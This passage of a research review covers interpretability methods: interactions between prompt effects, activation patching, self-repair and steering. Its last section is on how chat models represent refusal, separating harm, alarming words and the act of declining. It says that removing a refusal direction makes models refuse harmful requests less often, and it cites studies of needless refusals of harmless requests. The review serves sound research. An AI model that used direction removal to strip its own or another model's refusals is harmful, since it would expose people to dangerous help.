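Puzzles about months cannot work without an interaction, so they may be a special case. Recalling a fact is closer to the Australian example. A model might retrieve the capital and then put it into the form the question requires, in which case the difficulties of the fact and the format should add. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested this with 230 facts and six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each format and examined 105 checkpoints, which are versions of the model OLMo-3-7B saved during training. They measured the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing.

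They found an interaction between fact and format at every checkpoint. These are the shares of the variation at four of them:

| Checkpoint | Format | Fact | Interaction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| End of the main training stage | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| After training on long texts | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Final model | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

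Early in training, the model could not yet handle some formats, so format accounted for almost all the variation and left little for an interaction to explain. In the final model, the interaction accounts for 38% of the variation not due to paraphrases. This figure depends on the scale, as interactions between effects of different sizes often do. Without the adjustment for guessing, the interaction's share of the total variation was 41% instead of 23%.

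These results concern the model's answers, where an interaction could arise after a shared retrieval step. Elhelo and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads and neurons that a model needs for one fact in one format. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set reduced accuracy by 29% to 89% in its own format and by at most 8% elsewhere. They had optimised the sets for this selectivity, so the result shows that selective sets exist, but not that the model stores a complete copy of each fact for every format. The result still makes a single, unchanging retrieval step less plausible.

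Houghton and colleagues measured an interaction in the activations themselves. They took words that can belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and averaged each word's activations in each class over many sentences. They then split the variation in these averages into the effect of the word, the effect of the class, and the interaction, which is whatever is specific to a combination such as "walk" as a verb. In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the interaction accounted for less than 1% of the variation at the first layer and between 5% and 24% at the last. The informative result is this growth, since the interaction had to start near zero because "walk" has the same initial vector whatever its class.

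For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the effect of class in all six models. Averaging differences leaves out this interaction, because the difference-in-means direction between verbs and nouns contains only the effect shared across words. From Houghton and colleagues' figures for the last layer, that shared effect makes up between 25% and 41% of the average squared difference between a word's two uses. The rest varies from word to word but also contains information about class. After the shared direction was removed, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy in the two largest models.

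The noun and verb uses came from different sentences, so the interaction could have reflected the surrounding text. Houghton and colleagues estimated that the preceding context explained 8% to 21% of the interaction at the last layer, across the noun-verb contrast and a second contrast between subjects and objects.

### Large interactions and interactions that matter

The length of an interaction vector is a poor guide to its importance. In Xu's experiments, deleting a large interaction sometimes had almost no effect on the predictions. Xu suggests that normalisation may remove part of the interaction before it reaches the next layer, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that the model reads the prompt again after the deletion.

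Arora and colleagues found that some well-organised interactions were apparently useless. The interaction between the second and third months reflected the gap between them, as did the one between the third and the first, but deleting either barely changed the accuracy. The model doesn't need either gap to answer the question. Similar patterns appeared when the prompt only asked for the month after $C$, so they can arise just because several months occur together. These two interactions were also smaller than the useful one, which may partly explain their lack of effect. In one set of prompts at layer 15, they were between a quarter and four-fifths as long as the useful interaction when the months differed.

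Later layers also seem to absorb small disturbances of any kind. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations by increasing angles and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect, but past a certain angle the effect grew quickly. They compared directions built from prompt pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", with mixtures of two such directions. An even mixture needed a rotation about 5% larger to have the same effect, according to their fitted curve. Mixtures of random directions showed no such difference.

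The 5% departs only modestly from what overall size would predict. The flat region around each activation matters more, because an interaction may be too small to move the activation out of that region, and then it doesn't affect the output. Two prompt changes may also add perfectly in an early layer, with each too weak to move the activation out of the region alone but strong enough together. The output would then show an interaction that was absent from the activations.

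A claim of additivity has to specify where in the model it applies and which measure it uses. Houghton and colleagues did not test the effect of deleting the interaction they found, but they measured it again in the next-token scores. Its share changed by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the model's final step does not filter it out.

### Where additivity holds

The effects of two prompt changes add up exactly before information from the two changes meets. For many weak cues, adding their effects on the log-odds of an answer is a reasonable approximation. For strong changes such as a persona and a task, the sum of the effects gives roughly the right direction in the early and middle layers, near the start of the answer, but the evidence that the model doesn't need the interaction between the changes there is weaker than Xu's divergences suggest. Additivity is least likely in later layers,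 and it fails completely where the answer depends on a relation between parts of the prompt.

None of these studies varied whether a model was lying, refusing or being tested, and most of the models were small. An instruction to lie about Australia's capital could act like a persona, whose effect on the activation roughly adds to the question's effect. But a false answer has to differ from the true one, so the instruction and the fact must combine somewhere, as the months do. The study of alarming words comes closer to a safety question. In that study, part of the difference just before the answer depended on the particular combination of word and request.

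## Swapping activations between paired prompts to find causes

Activation patching tests whether a difference between two activations affects the model's answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Paris" and "Rome".

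### Three runs and one number

Patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the same place, and let the later layers compute from it.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the answer in that prompt. A single activation often moves the model only part of the way, so researchers measure the shift in logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let $LD$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

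$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}{LD_{\text{Eiffel}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

With these invented logits, it is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5:

| Run | Paris | Rome | $LD$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Colosseum | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Colosseum with one activation from the Eiffel Tower run | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for Paris. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model further towards Rome.

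Some patches have a guaranteed result. Copying the residual stream at "The", before the prompts differ, must give 0, and copying it at the last token after the last layer must give 1. The informative patches are between these two points, and researchers usually try many layers, positions and prompt pairs, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains.

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences over probabilities, partly because a probability cannot fall below zero. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". An attention step consists of several units called heads, and two heads in this model are known to make the right name less likely. They flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Using the logit difference, they flagged both of these heads,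 but using the probability, they flagged only one. In the run they patched, the right name already had an average probability of only 0.03, so even a head that reduced this to zero would barely have passed the threshold, which was a drop of 0.027.

### The second prompt decides what a patch can find

Both landmark prompts should be completed with a location. If some component detects that the answer should be a place, it presumably does the same thing in both runs, so swapping its activation has no effect, even if the model could not answer without it. A researcher could look for this component by pairing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Eiffel Tower opened in", which should be completed with a date. But this pair would not reveal the components that identify the landmark, which is the same in both prompts.

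Zhang and Nanda found a similar effect in the sentences about names. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they found at most one of the three name movers by patching. Name movers are the heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, they found all three with almost every version of the method. They suggest that changing different words traces different information, because the first change reverses which name is the answer and the second changes the names themselves. They recommend trying several changes where the task allows it.

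The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the partner of every prompt for this reason. *MIB* states that the partner largely defines the task. If the partner contains a random name in place of "Mary", for example, the experiment measures how the model chooses "Mary" over a random name, not how it produces "Mary" at all.

Researchers can add random noise to the vectors for the key words instead of choosing a partner prompt, but this can disrupt other processing. In GPT-2 XL, noise made factual recall appear to peak in feed-forward networks around layer 16. Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker peak with matched facts. Noise also disrupted the name-mover attention heads, which normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they split their attention more evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. With a swapped name,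 they still attended more to one name, as they normally do.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that replacing an activation can harm performance because it deletes information about the prompt and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. On the task with names, this did 11% as much damage for a typical component as replacing the output with zero, 18% as much as using the output for another random prompt, and 89% as much as using the output for a matched partner. This is good evidence for matching, although a partner may leave some useful information in place. Li and Janson also warn that a suitable partner may be difficult or impossible to find for more general behaviours.

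### What a patch adds to a subtraction

A successful patch shows that the model can use something in the difference between two activations, which subtraction alone does not show. But the patch transfers everything that differs between the activations, and the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in country, age and shape as well as city. Likewise, an activation copied from the prompt that asks for a lie about Australia's capital could carry the instruction to lie or just the tone of the word "lie". Patching therefore still needs a well-matched pair.

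A patch that leaves the output unchanged is also ambiguous. *PatchLens* interprets this result as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere, but the information could be in the patched activation and in several other places, so that changing one copy is not enough.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) extended patching to long written reasoning. They gave two models descriptions of ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a DeepSeek model. The researchers found explicit mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses.

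The two prompts had different lengths, and the models would normally write different responses to them. Im and colleagues therefore held a response fixed and compared the model's predictions for each next token under the two prompts. They trained a small module to edit the activations so that the predictions under one prompt matched those under the other. They used this module to find influential positions, then patched the model's own activations at those positions. A substantial part of the suggestion's influence passed through the question and through filler tokens, such as line breaks and indentation. Because the response was fixed, the experiment doesn't capture any influence the suggestion has by changing what the model writes earlier in the response.

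They also trained a version of the module to reproduce the activations instead of the predictions. In DeepSeek, this version produced closer activations but recovered only 20.4% of the shift in predictions, compared with 47.8% for the original. So an activation close to the right one may still have the wrong effect.

### A patch that works through an unused route

Researchers often try to find which direction within an activation matters by searching for the one whose patch changes the answer most. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching such a direction can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

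Their simplest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It turns an input into three numbers, then outputs twice the second number plus the third:

| | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two original activations score 1 and 5 on this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the first activation to raise its score to 5. The third number does not change, but the output becomes 5, as if the input had changed, because the patch uses the variation in the first number to make the second nonzero.

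Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They patched between sentences that listed Mary and John in opposite orders, and measured how this changed the model's preference for the right name. Replacing the whole activation inside the feed-forward network at layer 8 strengthened the preference by 8%. But patching only a single direction within that activation, one they had found by searching, reduced the preference by 46.7%.

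At least three quarters of the dimensions of this activation have no effect on the network's output. If the direction really carried the information, removing its component in these dimensions should make little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5%. In a similar test of a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The illusion is therefore avoidable, but a change in the output is not enough to rule it out.

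One could object that the distinction between used and unused routes is arbitrary, because a different choice of axes in the three-number network would make (1, 1, 0) the genuine carrier. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but argue that in a real model the new axes would have to mix activations from different components, which makes them much less natural.

### When the rest of the model responds

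Researchers also test components by removing them, usually by replacing their output with zero, an average or the output from an unrelated prompt. Treating the drop in performance as the component's contribution assumes that everything else still works as it did before the removal, which is the pure insertion assumption in reverse.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements, and found that later layers often partly compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and later feed-forward networks that normally lowered the top answer's logit lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

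This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by separating a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, from the total change when they remove it:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Delta\text{direct effect} + \text{self-repair}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair corresponds to the changes in the old steps in Donders's subtraction equation, but here researchers can measure the direct effect separately. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions when the total vector shrinks.

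Self-repair can hide most of a component's importance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 Small changes the 2.57 margin between the two names by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Patients with damage to both reading pathways show the same kind of interaction.

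Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. They therefore rank heads by how much more their removal matters after the name movers have been removed. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on to replace a removed component. On their account, some later components oppose its signal all the time, and removing the signal ends the opposition. They tested this by varying the strength of the signal instead of deleting it. Let $\lambda$ be 1 at the normal strength, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ is then

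$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If, for example, $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally and +1 when the signal is neutral. It appears to compensate for the lost signal, but it follows the same rule in both cases. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 components and directions that the signal could reach had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

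This may not be the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both a growing response from backup heads and a release of suppression as researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads did not reproduce the backup response. But the dispute matters less for pure insertion than it might seem, because even under Ahmad and colleagues' fixed rule, a later component's contribution depends on the earlier one, so removing the earlier one changes more than its own contribution.

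### Directions that detect without controlling

A direction in activation space can separate two conditions perfectly and still fail to control the behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference-in-means direction also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

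The difference-in-means direction was almost perpendicular to one that promotes refusal words such as "cannot", with a cosine similarity of −0.06. A second detection direction, built from the model's output weights, had a similarity of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83°. Steering with this second direction partly worked, lowering made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. The strongest evidence for a gap between detection and control therefore comes from the difference-in-means direction, the one most researchers would use.

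A large angle between two directions does not reliably indicate a problem with either one. The two detection directions were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.11, yet both detected invented things almost perfectly. Galeone and colleagues also studied whether the model wrapped data in formatting marks. One direction detected this behaviour and eliminated it in every test, even though it was nearly perpendicular to a direction built from activations for the same behaviour.

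They then rotated the second detection direction by 15° towards refusal. On new questions, adding the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented things and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. It is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because in a preliminary test on 20 invented things, the rotated direction led to 18 refusals and the original one to 17.

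Two other studies found similar gaps. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B when it faced conflicting instructions. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases had a success score of only 0.156, compared with 0.530 for an average of probes trained on individual conflicts. *Representation Without Control* (2026) could tell from a Gemma model's activations, even on new prompts, whether a prompt described earlier gains and losses as final, but steering along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's risk-taking.

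However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that across 36 datasets, steering worked better where the two sets of activations were further apart along the difference-in-means direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation across several model families. These results are compatible with the failures, because a correlation across behaviours allows exceptions. Two groups can also have a perfect AUROC with only a small gap between them, and the first study's measure of separation takes the size of that gap into account.

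### What it takes to claim a circuit

Hu and colleagues distinguish whether changing a component affects a behaviour (its causal relevance) from what the component does (its causal role). For example, temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The immediate disruption therefore reflects the shock to other circuits as well as the loss of the region's own function. To establish a component's role, they recommend stating the operation it is supposed to perform and predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

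Suppose patching the activation from the last token of "Eiffel Tower" into "The Colosseum is in" changes the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The activation might carry the landmark's identity or only its city. To test this, a researcher can patch the same activation into "The Colosseum opened in", since the words after "Eiffel Tower" cannot affect it. If it carries the identity, the predicted date should change to the Eiffel Tower's, and if it carries only the city, the date should stay the same.

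A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that is supposed to explain how a model performs a task. Researchers commonly score one by its faithfulness. They replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the partner prompt and calculate

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. With the landmark numbers, the full model scores 4 and a model with everything replaced scores −3. A circuit that scores 3.3 has a faithfulness of 6.3/7, or 0.9.

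The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues averages the distance between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a perfect score is 0. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of an open competition on this benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the best methods scored 0.02, while random circuits scored 0.75. But one of those best methods scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, so success on one task and model is weak evidence that a method will work on others.

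A circuit with high faithfulness can also leave out components the model needs. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, swapping one activation for the other changes nothing, so a circuit can score 1 without including that component.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a circuit requires that patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Because of self-repair, the three name movers would fail the second requirement, since the model keeps most of its preference for the right name without them. Researchers therefore have to look for backups and remove them too. When Gong and colleagues added the backup heads they had identified to the incomplete circuit, their measure of what it was missing fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

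Researchers who claim to have found a circuit should also specify the prompt pairs they used, since other pairs might reveal other components. If the claim relies on a direction within an activation, they should check that the effect remains after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. If they say what each component does, they should test this with experiments like the one with the opening date, in which a component with a different role would produce a different result.

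## Refusal: separating harm, alarming words and the act of declining

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. To find out how a model does this, researchers usually average its internal activations just before it answers, once over harmful requests and once over harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a difference-in-means direction. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) write in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing this direction can make a model refuse harmful requests less often, and that strengthening it can make the model refuse harmless ones.

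These effects don't show what the direction represents. "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?" differ in at least four ways, which other requests can pull apart:

| What differs | Bomb | Cake | A request that breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The answer could help someone hurt people | Harmless | "How do I get my grandmother to sign away her house?" is harmful but sounds mild |
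| Topic | Weapons | Baking | "When was the first atomic bomb tested?" is about weapons but harmless |
| Vocabulary | Contains an alarming word | Contains none | "How do I kill a frozen program?" sounds alarming but is harmless |
| Decision | The model declines | The model answers | Any harmless request that the model declines |

Averaging over many requests removes much of the difference in topic, as long as the harmful ones cover a range of subjects such as weapons, fraud and harassment. The harmful and harmless sets still differ in vocabulary, and a classifier that saw only the words could probably tell them apart. They also differ in the model's decision, because it declines most of the harmful requests and answers most of the harmless ones.

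### Two effects in one subtraction

Suppose we sort requests by whether they are harmful and by what the model does with them. These are invented averages for one number in the activation:

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 |
| Harmless | 5 | 2 |

The usual contrast compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it accepts, which gives 12 − 2 = 10. The main effect of harm is the average of 12 − 5 and 8 − 2, or 6.5. The main effect of refusal is the average of 12 − 8 and 5 − 2, or 3.5. The two add up to 10, and they would do so for any four numbers, even if harm and refusal interact. If $m$ is the average activation in a cell and $E$ is a main effect, then

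$$m_{\text{harmful, refused}} - m_{\text{harmless, accepted}} = E_{\text{harm}} + E_{\text{refusal}}$$

As in the Stroop example, this is one equation with two unknowns. The other two cells give the second equation. The average for refused harmless requests minus the average for accepted harmful ones is $E_{\text{refusal}} - E_{\text{harm}}$, here 5 − 8 = −3. So researchers also need the requests the model gets wrong, which the usual contrast leaves out.

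### Requests that the model gets wrong

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four kinds of request. They recorded activations at two positions: the last token of the request itself, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. At each position they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless ones that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to:

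| Position | Harmful requests it accepted | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | Closer to the harmful cluster | Closer to the harmless cluster |
| End of the prompt | Closer to the accepted cluster | Closer to the refused cluster |

The activations therefore cluster by harm at the end of the request and by the model's decision a few tokens later. Both positions come after the whole request, so missing information at the earlier one does not explain the difference.

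The four kinds of request do not make a true factorial experiment, because researchers can choose whether a request is harmful but not whether the model refuses it. The model may refuse the harmless requests that sound alarming and accept the harmful ones that sound mild. This difference in wording would not explain the result at the end of the request, where alarming wording should have moved the refused harmless requests towards the harmful cluster. At the end of the prompt, though, wording could produce the same grouping as the model's decision to refuse or accept.

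Zhao and colleagues then built a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request and compared it with a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish the directions.

### Asking whether a request could cause harm

To distinguish them, Zhao and colleagues designed what they call a reply inversion task. They described a user's request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The word that sounds like a refusal is now the right answer for a harmless request. The researchers illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

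| Request | Without steering | Steered with the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as we would expect if it changed the model's assessment of the request. Adding it makes the model more likely to refuse a request for a cake recipe but also more likely to answer "Certainly" here, so it can't simply promote words of refusal.

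The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because the direction may just promote the word "No". Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model still represents the request as harmless, but promoting "No" would give the same answer even if the model represented the request as harmful. In the bomb example, the direction turns a correct "Certainly" into "No", which suggests that it does promote the word. The task would be more informative if the two answers were neutral labels, such as A and B, with their meanings swapped in half the prompts.

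A reader commenting on the researchers' post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* noted that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the "refusal rate" in this task is the rate of "No" answers, and that the direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words of refusal. If the prompt did not ask for a particular word, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No". The direction may therefore represent a way of starting a reply more than a decision not to help.

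### A partial replication

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated parts of this work on other model families. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. The cosine similarity between this direction and a refusal direction taken from later in the text was 0.16, close to the earlier figure for Llama 2.

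In the reply inversion task, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson then compared the direction in Llama with random directions of the same length, since any large enough change to an activation can disturb a model's answers. In this test, the harmfulness direction reversed none of the replies and pushed them towards "safe". The replication's causal evidence therefore comes only from Qwen2.5-14B, in which two thirds of the replies did not change.

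The similarity between the two directions also depends heavily on how researchers build them. When Reblitz-Richardson measured both at the end of the request in GPT-OSS, the cosine similarity was 0.98 instead of 0.16. The two directions came from overlapping sets of requests, so the subtractions that produced them were almost the same. During the model's written reasoning, where the contrasts overlapped less, the similarity was 0.49.

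Low similarity between the refusal and harmfulness directions can also mislead. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) withdrew an earlier reading of harm and refusal as separate features after a two-by-two test of harm and alarming words. If the harmless requests that a model refuses mostly sound alarming, a refusal direction built from them will partly reflect the wording. It could then have little in common with the harmfulness direction even if the model refuses mainly because of harm. The case for separate representations is stronger when it is based on how all four kinds of request group, or on different effects from steering along each direction, than on the angle between the two directions.

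### How much of the moral content does refusal use?

Even if the model represents harm separately from refusal, its decision whether to refuse could depend on harm alone or on a broader assessment of right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this by patching between matched requests in OLMo-3-7B, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. To avoid mixing several properties, the patches copied only the part of the difference that lay along a few directions associated with moral content, found by comparing moral texts with neutral ones.

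The table gives the share of a full patch's effect that each restricted patch reproduced. The effects are changes along two directions in the activations, one for moral judgement and one for refusal:

| Moral directions included | Effect on judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Patching more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Patching a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, about as much as any of the larger sets. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm but on little else in the model's representation of morality. About three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions, and the experiment does not identify its source. Vocabulary and topic are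 obvious candidates, because the paired requests still differ in both.

The gap between judgement and refusal is also uncertain. With 42 pairs for refusal, the 95% interval for a related measure of the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The experiment measured movement along a refusal direction rather than actual refusals, which were rare. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most seriously harmful requests.

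Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while patching the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in that model therefore seems to draw on moral content beyond harm. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two and was inconclusive, with only 19 pairs. So a direction labelled "refusal" may depend on different things in different models, even if researchers extract it the same way.

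### Crossing requests with alarming words

None of these experiments varies vocabulary independently of the request, as Zhang and colleagues did by adding words such as "bomb" or "garden". For each of their 96 prompts $p$ and 24 word pairs $w$, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the one with the alarming word and split the result into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

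The split works like the one for the puzzles about months. Here $\mu$ is the average difference, $A_p$ is how far the average for one prompt departs from it, $B_w$ is the same for one word pair, and $I_{pw}$ is what remains for a particular combination. These are their shares of the squared length of the differences in Qwen3.5-4B, at the last two tokens before the answer:

| Part | What it contains | Second-to-last token | Last token |
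|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | The effect common to all the prompts and word pairs | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| $A_p$ | How the effect changes with the prompt | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| $B_w$ | How the effect changes with the word pair | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| $I_{pw}$ | What is specific to the combination | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The "prompt effect" is the amount by which a request changes the effect of an alarming word. It does not include the difference between one request and another, which the subtraction has already removed. In the terms of the Stroop table, only $\mu$ is a main effect of alarming vocabulary, and the other three parts are interactions. These interactions make up 70% of the total at the second-to-last token and 79% at the last one, so the effect of an alarming word depends heavily on its setting, as the effects of personas and facts can.

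A shared part of 0.30 is still substantial. If the differences all had the same length, their average cosine similarity with $\mu$ would be $\sqrt{0.30}$, or about 0.55, which is very unlikely for unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. The agreement is much clearer after averaging over the prompts, when the average difference for 21 of the 24 word pairs had a cosine similarity of between 0.82 and 0.96 with $\mu$. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal, so a study that used only "bomb" as its alarming word would have tested one of the least typical examples.

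To test whether the shared part is related to refusal, Zhang and colleagues divided the prompts and the word pairs into four groups each. They computed $\mu$ from three groups of each, then tested it on combinations in which both the prompt and the word pair were new. For each combination, they measured how far the difference extended along $\mu$ and how much the alarming word changed the refusal rate. They then subtracted each prompt's and each word pair's average from both measurements. The rank correlation between the two was 0.65.

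Removing the averages makes this test demanding, because a direction that identified only alarming words, or only prompts that the model was close to refusing, would have failed it. The remaining correlation concerns particular combinations, so some of the interaction in the activations corresponds to an interaction in the model's behaviour. Averaging out this interaction would give a cleaner direction but a less complete account of when the model refuses.

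The design shows that alarming words can cause some of the computation that precedes a refusal, even when the written request stays the same. It does not fully separate alarming words from harm, because a model may treat an added "bomb" as part of what the user wants.

### Several directions that act alike

Models also decline harmless requests, such as incomplete questions or tasks they cannot do. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request. For each, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests that the model accepted from the average for requests in that category that it refused. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. In others, the request was incomplete, had no definite answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated the model as a person. The remaining category came from a benchmark for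 needless refusals of harmless requests.

In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for most pairs of categories had cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were much closer, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and needless refusals were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, since directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities of 0.97 or more.

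However, a similarity of 0.5 could arise here without a shared mechanism, because ten of the 11 directions subtract an average taken from the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose that the averages for two categories of refusal and for the harmless requests are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions that start at the harmless corner are 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common. The similarity of 0.92 is well above this level. The direction for needless refusals, which has its own set of harmless requests, has some of the lowest similarities with the categories unrelated to safety, as one would expect if the shared baseline had raised the others.

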